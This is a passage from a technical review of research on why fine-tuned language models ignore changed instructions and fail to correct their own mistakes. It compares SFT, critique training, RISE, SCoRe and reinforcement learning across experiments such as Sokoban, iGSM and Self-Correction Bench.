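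A search program supplied 3,981 training examples, each pairing a position with the correct next move. All came from 6 × 6 grids with one box, and every prompt named the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. Some test puzzles were just as easy, but their prompts replaced these names with the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or an arbitrary mixture of symbols.

After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original names for the moves and none with any of the new ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 92% to zero. To test whether the unfamiliar prompt had disrupted the models' play or they were still choosing the right moves but using the old names, Lin and colleagues showed them the new names and scored their replies by the old ones. Qwen then solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%. The models were playing well but answering "Up" where the prompt asked for "1", so they had learned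 to ignore the instruction to use the new names.

Early in training, most of the models' replies still used the names in the prompt, and success with the new names rose briefly before collapsing. Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed an ability the models already had.

Llama behaved the same way in the card game. It solved 71% of the problems when face cards counted as 10 and none when they counted as 5 or 7, but 68% when Lin and colleagues showed it a new value and scored it by the old one. Ignoring the instruction explains three of the four cases, and the exception is Qwen in the card game. Qwen solved 61% under the training rule, about 24% under the new rules, and 1% when shown a new rule but scored by the old one, so it had not simply kept the old values.

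### Why a constant instruction carries no learning signal

Suppose every training prompt contains the same instruction c and a varying position x, and the correct reply is y. SFT lowers the average of −log p(y | c, x). One possible model computes the right direction and looks up its name in c. Another computes the direction but always writes "Up", "Down", "Left" or "Right". Both assign the same probability to every reply in the training set, so they have the same loss. More data of this kind can't favour either. They differ only in p(y | c′, x), where c′ is an instruction that never occurs in training.

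Which of the two solutions the model learns depends on its starting weights and on which is easier to reach. A direct link from the position to the word "Up" is apparently easier, and the loss does not penalise it.

To remove this shortcut, Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each Sokoban example and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. A model that finds the right direction but ignores these meanings has to guess the word. Even if it always picks one of the four listed words, its average loss on that word can't fall below ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that uses the stated meanings can bring the loss close to zero, so training now favours reading the instruction.

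In a set of mathematical problems with worked solutions, the request is also always the same, whether stated or implied: solve the problem. A model that reads the request can therefore get the same loss as one that solves whatever it receives. This would explain why most of the mathematical models in MathChat ignored requests for a new problem, but nobody has scored those models in a way that would confirm it, as Lin and colleagues did for Sokoban.

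Ignoring an instruction does no harm if only its wording changes. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models under one fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and tested them with ten paraphrases of the instruction. After training, the standard deviation of the score across paraphrases fell by 67% to 71% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 54% to 57% for one with 4 billion. With 8 billion parameters, it fell after training on one instruction and rose after training on another, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

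These results are compatible with the failure in Sokoban, because a model that ignores its instruction will respond the same way to every paraphrase of it. A developer who tested only paraphrases could wrongly conclude that the model understands instructions well.

How much variety a model needs is less clear. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small language models to apply replacement rules to strings, such as replacing the first "iss" in "mississippi" with "art" to get "martissippi". They kept the training set at one million examples and varied the number of rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, while those trained on more than 1,000 did, even though they saw each rule less often. The rules also had to differ in kind, since models trained only on highly repetitive patterns did badly on less regular ones.

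Those thresholds probably don't apply to a pretrained model, which can already follow instructions and only has to keep doing so. In the card game, Lin and colleagues varied the values of the face cards within a fairly small set, such as all 8, all 9, or 7, 8 and 9. This variation was enough to make both of their models much better at using a new value.

### Varied instructions and written reasoning

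Lin and colleagues also tested harder puzzles, with a 10 × 10 grid, two boxes, or both. The next table gives Qwen's success rates on Sokoban, in per cent. In the last column, the prompt shows new names but the scoring accepts only the old ones, so a high score means the model ignores the instruction.

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes | Scored by old names |
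|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| Answers, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| Chain of thought, varied names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 | 0 |

Varying the names in training raised success with unseen names from zero to between 84% and 92%. It lowered success with the original names by 7 points and didn't help with the harder puzzles. Chain of thought helped with two boxes but, by itself, not with the larger grid. Combining it with varied names gave the best or equal best result on every kind of puzzle.

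The card game shows more clearly that a changed rule and a harder calculation are different obstacles. These are Llama's success rates, in per cent:

| Training | Faces count as 10 | As 5 | As 7 | As 12 | As 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Answers, varied values | 82 | 64 | 72 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 96 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
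| Chain of thought, varied values | 97 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 83 | 72 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Training on varied values was enough when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, which the model had already seen on ordinary cards. But under Chu and colleagues' test rule, which made face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, varied values raised the success rate only from zero to 6%. Adding chain of thought raised it to 89%. The original model therefore probably failed both because SFT had taught it to ignore the rule and because training on answers alone had not taught it a method that worked for larger numbers.

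Chain of thought also helped Llama follow the new card values even when the training prompts never varied. Perhaps writing out the value of each card before calculating makes the model use the prompt. In Sokoban, the same kind of training was less reliable, and Qwen solved only 22% of the puzzles with mixed symbols.

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can match RL if the data is good enough. But their chain-of-thought examples were correct responses from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same puzzles, so the best SFT models were imitating a model trained with RL. Their results are good evidence that the SFT loss doesn't prevent a model from handling new rules, but weaker evidence that a developer could skip RL. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average over the test conditions, which somewhat inflates the scores. Two later papers, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning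 SFT* and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, likewise attribute part of the difference between SFT and RL to the training data.

Another experiment supports the view that the models could follow new names before fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared distance between the current and original weights. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the Sokoban puzzles with new names, but its success with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. The penalty preserved some of the model's ability to follow instructions but made it learn the puzzle less well. Varying the names preserved more of that ability and also led the model to learn the puzzle better.

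Following renamed moves is much easier than answering a follow-up question, because the prompt states exactly what each new name means, the goal stays the same, and the model doesn't have to build on its own earlier answers. The Sokoban results are therefore strong evidence about why fine-tuned models ignore instructions, but they provide little evidence about how these models use a conversation's history.

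### Mistakes and corrections in pretraining

A model that builds on its earlier answers also has to recover from the wrong ones. In the work on correction data mentioned earlier, Ye and colleagues asked whether training on mistakes would teach a model to correct them or to make them. They used iGSM, a collection of word problems that a program generates along with their solutions. Each problem defines many quantities in terms of one another, and the model has to compute each one after those it depends on. The arithmetic is easy because all numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

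The most common mistake on these problems is to start computing a quantity before the values it depends on are known. For example, if the number of daypacks depends on the number of film studios, and the number of film studios hasn't been computed yet, the error occurs as soon as the solution names the daypacks as the next quantity to compute. To make correction data, Ye and colleagues inserted false starts like this into correct solutions, each followed immediately by a special marker that cancels it. The solution then continues with a quantity that the model can compute.

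Before each step, the program inserts a false start with probability r, and after each false start it inserts another with the same probability. The expected number of false starts per step is r + r² + r³ + …, or r / (1 − r). With r = 0.2 this is one for every four steps, and with r = 0.5 it is one per step.

Ye and colleagues pretrained small models with the GPT-2 architecture entirely on iGSM problems. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so models whose data contained more mistakes were trained on fewer problems. The easier of the two training sets had problems with up to 15 operations, and its test problems had up to 23. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

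With r = 0.5, accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems rose from 78% to 94%. Average accuracy across all the tests rose from 91.8% without mistakes to 96.2% with r = 0.2 and 97.5% with r = 0.5. Masking the mistakes in the loss made almost no difference (96.3% and 97.7%), so the models learned something from the masked mistakes that they did not learn from correct solutions.

The models did not learn to make mistakes often, because the false starts were spread over many wrong quantities. If two quantities are ready to compute at some step and eight are not, then with r = 0.5 the two correct choices share half the probability, or 25% each, and the eight wrong ones share the other half, or about 6% each. A model that writes the most probable continuation will therefore begin correctly. With r = 0.2, the models used the cancelling marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems.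 With r = 0.5, they used it two to four times, and masking reduced this number.

Real solutions don't list which quantities can't be computed yet, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler way to make mistakes. They inserted a quantity from a later step at an earlier point and then cancelled it, without checking whether it could already be computed there. Average accuracy reached 95.5% when they did this at a rate of 0.1, but fell to 74.6% at 0.5. Imperfect mistakes can therefore help, but only in moderation. In *RetrySQL* (2025), an ordinary code model with 1.5 billion parameters also did better after continued pretraining on mistakes and corrections than after training on error-free data.

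### Detecting an error and correcting it

A model pretrained only on correct iGSM solutions already encodes most of the information needed to detect when it has named a quantity it can't yet compute. Ye and colleagues froze such a model and trained a small classifier on its internal state, along with a slight adjustment to its input layer. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity the model had just named was ready to compute, but it detected only about 60% of the model's own mistakes.

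The researchers then used the classifier while the model was writing. Whenever the classifier flagged an error, the software deleted the step and let the model try again, up to ten times per problem. This raised accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on corrections raised it to 95%. A perfect detector would have helped much more, because the model could have kept trying until it chose correctly by chance.

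A model can detect this kind of error by checking one named quantity against the values already computed, but to correct it, the model must find a different quantity that is both ready to compute and useful. Ye and colleagues suggest that this requires the model to revise its internal calculations, which would explain why correction is harder to add. In a conversation, a user who says "that's wrong" has already detected the error, but the model still has to find a better step. It usually also has to find where the solution first went wrong, whereas in iGSM the marker shows this.

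Ye and colleagues tested whether a developer could add this skill later. They took models pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned them on data with r = 0.2. Most of these runs used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and adds a restricted change to some of them. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the change is the product of a 768 × k matrix and a k × 768 matrix, where k is the rank. Rank 4 therefore requires training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The table gives average accuracy over all the tests, in per cent.

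| Training | Mistakes included in the loss | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on correct solutions only | 91.8 | (no mistakes) |
| Then low-rank fine-tuning, rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Then low-rank fine-tuning, rank 32 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Then low-rank fine-tuning, rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Pretraining on corrections from the start | 96.2 | 96.3 |

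Low-rank fine-tuning never raised the average by much more than a point, and at low ranks it lowered it. Masking, which hardly mattered in pretraining, made a difference of more than 5 points at rank 4. Full fine-tuning worked as well as pretraining on corrections, but it used as many additional tokens as the original pretraining.

A shortage of data can't easily explain why low-rank fine-tuning failed, since it used as many tokens as pretraining did on the easier problems and half as many on the harder ones. The low rank may not fully explain the failure either. Ye and colleagues changed only the input layer and two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, which determine how the model draws on earlier text, and kept the rest of the network frozen even at rank 256. Error correction may require changes to those frozen weights.

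Ye and colleagues recommend including mistakes and corrections in pretraining data and strongly discourage waiting until fine-tuning to add them. Their full fine-tuning result makes that advice look too strong, although it doesn't show what a developer could achieve with a few thousand examples.

It is also uncertain how far the advice applies to ordinary language models. The iGSM models were trained only on iGSM problems, and the data for those pretrained on correct solutions contained no retracted statements. An ordinary model's training data includes arguments, forum threads and lessons in which people point out mistakes. Ye and colleagues reply that writers usually delete an error instead of leaving it on the page with its correction, so even a very large body of text may contain few examples like theirs.

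Errors in iGSM also take a single form, which makes them easy to imitate in training data. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned ordinary models on planted errors and their corrections. On small Sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors that a copy of the same model made after training on correct solutions.

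## Planted errors and training on corrections

A model that does not correct its own mistake may be unable to, or it may have the ability without using it. Wu and colleagues' Sudoku result, where a model recognised planted errors far more often than real ones, fits either explanation. Tsui (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Self-Correction Bench*, a paper since revised, by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply.

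### The same error in two places

Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the planted answer is 3. In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the software begins the model's reply with the wrong answer. The model then continues the reply and can either correct the answer or stop. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the 3 in the user's message but stops after the 3 in its own reply. Unlike in MathChat's error-correction task, the user never says that anything is wrong.

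Tsui used three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions like this one. The second has 1,313 GSM8K problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution. The third has 448 harder problems, with solutions in which a language model had made a genuine mistake. The self-correction blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

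For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 65.2% of the GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019 / 0.652, or 0.971. A value of 0 would mean that the position of the error made no difference.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

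| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder problems | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, and Qwen3 14B corrected 0.4%.

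Tsui concludes that the models have the knowledge to correct these errors but fail to use it. That is hard to dispute for the trivial questions. On longer problems, though, a model that does well when the error is in the user's message may only be solving the problem from scratch, as some models did in MathChat.

The two conditions also differ in where the model starts writing. If the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but if the error is in the model's reply, the model continues from the end of a finished solution, where it would usually stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of who appears to have made the mistake. The benchmark also doesn't test the usual situation in a real conversation, where the model's wrong answer is in an earlier message and the model starts a new reply after the user's next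 question. The blind spot therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses in follow-up rounds.

Moving an error into the user's message helped much less when the model had made the error itself. Tsui drew on existing collections for mistakes that three small models had made and not corrected, then put each one in a user's message to the same model. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of their own mistakes that the models knew enough to catch.

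The contrast probably arises because models tend to make mistakes on problems that are hard for them, while many planted errors are in problems they could have solved. As Tsui also points out, the 64.5% average therefore does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in use.

### "Wait" and other correction words

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows anyone correcting a mistake. To test this, Tsui counted words and phrases such as "Wait", "No", "Hold on" and "However" in each example of several datasets. In five ordinary post-training sets, including OpenAssistant and Tulu 3, the median was zero and 95% of examples had at most one. In two sets of long reasoning traces, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, the medians were 30 and 170.

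These counts fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. Reasoning traces are much longer, so they contain more of most words, and "However" often introduces a contrast rather than a correction. A third set of reasoning traces, s1K-1.1, also had a median of zero.

Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer gives stronger evidence that the models could already correct planted errors. It cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" helped less. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6% with "Wait", 61.1% with "But" and 60.2% with "However".

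However, "Wait" came only after wrong answers in this test. A developer who added the word to every answer would also need to know how often it makes the model abandon a correct one.

Tsui also examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Tsui recorded them at the last token of each error and took the average difference between the two conditions, which is a direction in activation space. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model processes an error in its own reply moves the activations towards what they would be if the user had written the error.

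A moderate shift raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%, and a shift in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. The direction came from GSM8K, but shifting along it also raised Llama's accuracy on the other two sets. So the model's internal representation of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. But the shift closed only 38% of the gap between Llama's two GSM8K scores, and larger shifts sometimes lowered accuracy. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

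### Releasing a skill and teaching a new one

If the models already have the skill, a little training might be enough to make them use it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts for two epochs, using low-rank fine-tuning. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On GSM8K, accuracy after an error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so extra arithmetic practice can't explain the gain.

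Part of the drop in the blind spot came from lower accuracy on errors in the user's message, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K. The blind spot on these problems was 0.347 after fine-tuning, but it would have been 0.443 if that accuracy had not changed. The traces teach the model to reason at length as well as to correct itself, but Tsui concludes from a control run that the corrections account for a large share of the improvement.

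This success seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that low-rank fine-tuning on corrections barely helped. The most likely explanation is that the models started with different skills. Ye and colleagues' models had seen only correct solutions, so they had to learn how to correct a mistake. Llama could already correct most of the planted GSM8K errors when they came from the user, so it mainly had to learn when to use this skill. On the harder problems, adding "Wait" raised its accuracy from 2.0% to 19.4%, about the same as its 18.1% for errors in the user's message.

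Llama's scores after fine-tuning mostly support this explanation. On all three sets, it still did worse with errors in its own reply than with errors in the user's message, as expected if the training had brought out an existing skill. But on the harder problems, its accuracy with errors in the user's message rose from 18.1% to 29.5%, so it also seems to have learned something new from the traces.

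The two experiments also used different tests. Ye and colleagues' models had to recover from their own mistakes while solving long problems, whereas Tsui measured recovery from planted ones. Light fine-tuning may help much less with a model's own mistakes, since the model often doesn't know the right answer.

### Mistakes and critiques as extra training data

Researchers had trained models on corrections before this, often to improve their first answers. An, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced LeMa in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*. They collected wrong solutions from several models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had GPT-4 identify the wrong step, explain the error and finish the solution correctly. They kept a correction only if its final answer was right. They checked 50 corrections and rated 46 good or excellent and 4 poor.

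Each training example gives the model a question and a wrong solution as context, and the model learns to write the correction. For GSM8K, An and colleagues added about 13,000 of these examples to 32,000 ordinary worked solutions. LLaMA-2 70B then solved 83.5% of the test problems, compared with 81.4% after training on the ordinary solutions alone. All five models they trained improved on all five tests, by 0.3 to 4.6 points.

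Corrections seem to provide a benefit that more worked solutions do not. With the same number of training tokens, LLaMA-2 70B scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without. With the same number of examples, four of five models also did better with corrections. The exception was the smallest, LLaMA-2 7B. These differences are small, however. The 1.4-point gain is about 18 problems, and An and colleagues reported the best of 20 checkpoints for each model.

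LeMa also gives some support to Ye and colleagues' doubts about low-rank fine-tuning. As An and colleagues added corrections for new competition problems, full fine-tuning kept improving accuracy, while low-rank fine-tuning improved it only slightly. But they tested only first answers, so their results can't show whether the models became better at correcting mistakes in conversation.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, went further and removed ordinary answers from the training data. The model receives a question and an answer, and learns to write a critique that ends by calling the answer right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote 50,000 critiques of answers from educational websites and judged about 44% of the answers wrong.

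They compared this with three kinds of SFT on 50,000 examples: the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and new answers written by GPT-4o. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six mathematical tests.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Original answers | Answers judged correct | Answers by GPT-4o | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
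| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat the best SFT result by 3.5 to 10.4 points. The strength of the teacher can't explain this lead, because GPT-4o also wrote the answers in one of the comparison sets. Length explains little of it, since Qwen2.5-Math still averaged 55.2% when Wang, Yue and Chen used only critiques about as long as ordinary answers. The critiques helped even though about 20% of a sample of 50 contained mistakes.

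A model can therefore become better at answering questions by training on examples in which it never answers one. This is out-of-format generalisation from discussing solutions to writing them, the reverse of what MathChat tests. It probably depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math solved 91.6% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning and 90.9% after it, but it improved on harder tests.

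Training on critiques may also improve conversation. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, Qwen2.5-Math scored 6.49 out of 10 after training on critiques and 5.38 after training on GPT-4o's answers. The researchers reported only the overall score, so the gain may have come from the first replies rather than the follow-ups.

But the same model could not use critiques to improve its own answers. It solved 78.8% of the MATH problems when it answered directly, and 77.9% with the same sampling settings when it critiqued each answer and tried again after a negative verdict, up to eight times. It sometimes approved its own errors or rejected correct answers.

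Later work trained models on critiques of their own answers. *Critique Fine-Tuning* had already tried replacing the website answers with Qwen2.5-Math's own, with GPT-4o still writing the critiques, and the average fell only from 57.1% to 55.1%. In the format described in *Double-Checker* (2025), the critique of a wrong first answer is followed by new reasoning and a new answer. When the model is in use, it can repeat this cycle until it judges its answer correct.

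Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, also removed the stronger teacher. Each model wrote both the answers and the critiques, and the researchers kept only the critiques that agreed with the known solutions. Training on these critiques raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 58.5% to 61.7% on four tests. Training it on the same number of its own correct solutions gave 59.1%. For two models with 1.5 billion parameters, critiques added at most half a point.

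The researchers also report that the models reflected more effectively after training, as measured by the share of reflection words that appear in correct answers. This share would rise with accuracy even if the reflections were no more useful, so the accuracy scores are better evidence. The tests behind those scores use isolated questions, as do most of the tests in *Critique Fine-Tuning*.

### Someone else's errors and the model's own

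In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on corrections helps a model revise its own answer. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to attempt each of 500 MATH problems twice. After the first attempt, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error, using the same message whether the answer was right or wrong.

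Before any training, this message lowered Gemini's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, because Gemini ruined far more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Adding a word such as "Wait" to every answer could carry the same risk.

Kumar and colleagues then tried two kinds of SFT on text that Gemini had written. In the first, they kept only conversations in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. In the second, they paired a wrong answer with a separate correct answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were correct, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, their RL method. All figures are percentages of problems.

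| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| + pairs of correct answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on wrong and right answers paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| + pairs of correct answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

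The best SFT version scored 1.8 points higher on its second attempt than on its first, mostly because it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did. It corrected hardly more wrong answers than that model. The same method, with pairs of correct answers added to the training data, produced a model whose second attempt never changed the outcome.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is a mismatch between the errors in the training data and the errors the model makes later. Gemini wrote the data before it was fine-tuned, and fine-tuning changed its answers. In tests, as training went on, the model became better at correcting first attempts by the original Gemini and worse at correcting its own new ones.

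A programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro shows the same contrast. After SFT on paired answers, Gemini could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% and almost as many as the 60.6% it could repair after SCoRe. But when the models revised their own programs on the HumanEval test, the SFT model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. This is a large difference, although HumanEval has only 164 problems. A developer who tested the models only on supplied mistakes could have thought the two methods equally good.

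The other cause is that the model learns to change little or nothing in its second attempt. It can do well on the training examples either by repairing weak first answers or by giving a good first answer and repeating it. Only repairing weak answers teaches it to correct itself. Ordinary RL over two attempts had the same problem, because both strategies can earn the same reward.

Training on other models' errors can still help a model repair its own errors if something other than the model detects them. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step and reports errors. After SFT on 120,000 complete proofs, the model solved 38.9% of the test problems within eight attempts, but Lean's messages helped it little after the first attempt.

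The researchers then trained the model to build proofs over several turns and added 27,000 examples of fixing errors. The errors either came from a different model or were planted in correct proofs. The success rate rose to 50.4%, and the model repaired many more of its own faulty proofs. The rate reached 58.6% when the model saw only the problem, its latest attempt and Lean's message, rather than the whole conversation.

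More training and the multi-turn format may account for some of this improvement. Still, Lean reports what is wrong, so the model doesn't have to detect its own mistakes, and repairs learned from other models' mistakes remain useful. A user gives similar help by pointing to the faulty step in a conversation, but not by simply asking the next question.

### Training on fresh attempts

One way to keep the training errors up to date is to collect new ones after each round of training. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Recursive Introspection* with a method called RISE. The model attempts a problem several times, receiving a fixed message to reconsider after each attempt. A stronger model then sees the same conversation, including the mistakes, and writes a better response. The researchers train the first model on these responses by SFT, giving more weight to the better ones, then repeat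 the process with new attempts from the trained model.

The next table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K. The five-turn score uses the most common answer across the five turns, so some of the improvement may come from voting rather than correction. For comparison, the last column gives the result of a vote over five separate first attempts.

| Model and training | First attempt | Five turns | Five separate attempts |
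|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, no training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 22.8 |
| SFT on a stronger model's conversations | 32.9 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| + RISE, one round | 35.6 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| + RISE, two rounds | 37.3 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Single-turn SFT on RISE's correct answers | 27.4 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B, no training | 33.7 | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| + RISE, one round | 35.3 | 59.2 | 50.6 |

After two rounds of RISE, LLaMA-2 gained 17.7 points over five turns. A vote over separate attempts would have gained 13.7, so seeing its earlier attempts added about 4 points for LLaMA-2, and it added 8.6 for Mistral. Single-turn SFT on the correct answers from RISE's own data did much worse, so the stronger teacher alone doesn't explain the result. RISE is therefore good evidence that including a model's mistakes in the context teaches it something that isolated answers do not.

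The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. On MATH, LLaMA-2 scored 10.4% whether it took five turns or made separate attempts. When Qu and colleagues replaced the stronger teacher with the best of 16 responses from the model itself, Llama 3 8B scored 73.8% over five turns and 80.7% with separate attempts. They had the resources for only one round of this version and expected to need more.

SCoRe goes further by using new attempts from the current model throughout training. It is a form of RL with two stages, and both try to prevent the model from simply repeating its first answer. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore has to improve by revising. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

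bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, for example, the second attempt earns 3 for repairing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a correct one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −2 for spoiling a correct one.

On MATH, SCoRe's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first ones. The original model's second attempts were 11.2 points less accurate than its first, so Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of that improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although it had fewer wrong answers to correct. The best SFT version gained 1.8 points between attempts. SCoRe's advantage over it amounts to 13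 of the 500 problems, so the programming results are the stronger evidence for SCoRe.

Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. When the first attempts in training no longer came from the current model, the gain fell to 0.2 points. RL on single attempts gave the best first answers, at 61.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when the model revised them. Replacing SFT with RL was therefore not enough to teach revision when training included only one attempt per problem.

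## Comparisons with reinforcement learning and long reasoning traces

A model trained with single-round SFT could be poor at conversation because of the SFT loss or because of the single-round data. RL helps separate these causes because developers can apply it to both isolated problems and conversations. The SCoRe result for RL on single attempts suggests that the data is responsible, and other teams have since made similar comparisons, nearly all in mathematics.

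### Repeated answers after single-turn RL

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with single-turn RL on competition-style mathematics. They then gave it up to five turns per problem and told it to try again after each wrong answer. It gave the same answer on all five turns for about 70% of the problems it failed to solve.

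The researchers also compared published models before and after other teams trained them with RL. The share of a model's answers that did not repeat an earlier one fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, from 57.6% to 51.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All three already repeated answers before RL, the smallest most of the time, and RL increased the repetition.

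Their explanation starts from the probability q(y) that a model gives answer y to a certain question. Two independent attempts agree with probability Σ q(y)², and this can't be lower than exp(−H), where

H = −Σ q(y) ln q(y)

is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its answers. RL tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, which lowers H and so raises the minimum rate of repetition. If a model chooses equally among four answers, two attempts agree 25% of the time. If it gives one answer 93% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other three, the minimum is 72% and the actual rate is 87%. Five attempts will then all agree about 70% of the time.

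The argument assumes that the model draws every answer from the same distribution, whatever the user has said. It therefore shows that a model that ignores feedback will repeat itself more after RL, but does not explain why the model ignores feedback. After "try again", the model draws from q(y | question, earlier answer, feedback), so it could initially assign very high probability to its first answer and still change it when told that the answer is wrong.

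Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that the best possible model that uses the conversation does at least as well as the best one that ignores it. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. If it tries the more common wrong answer and then rules it out, its chance of success on the next attempt rises from 30% to 60%. But the proof is about the best possible model, which training may not produce.

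### Training with "try again"

To teach models to revise, the researchers put the problem, each wrong answer and a message such as "Try again" into the context, and let the model continue until it succeeds or runs out of turns. This needs only problems with known answers, so nobody has to write any dialogue. The reward has two parts:

reward = γᵗ − λ(1 − E / T)

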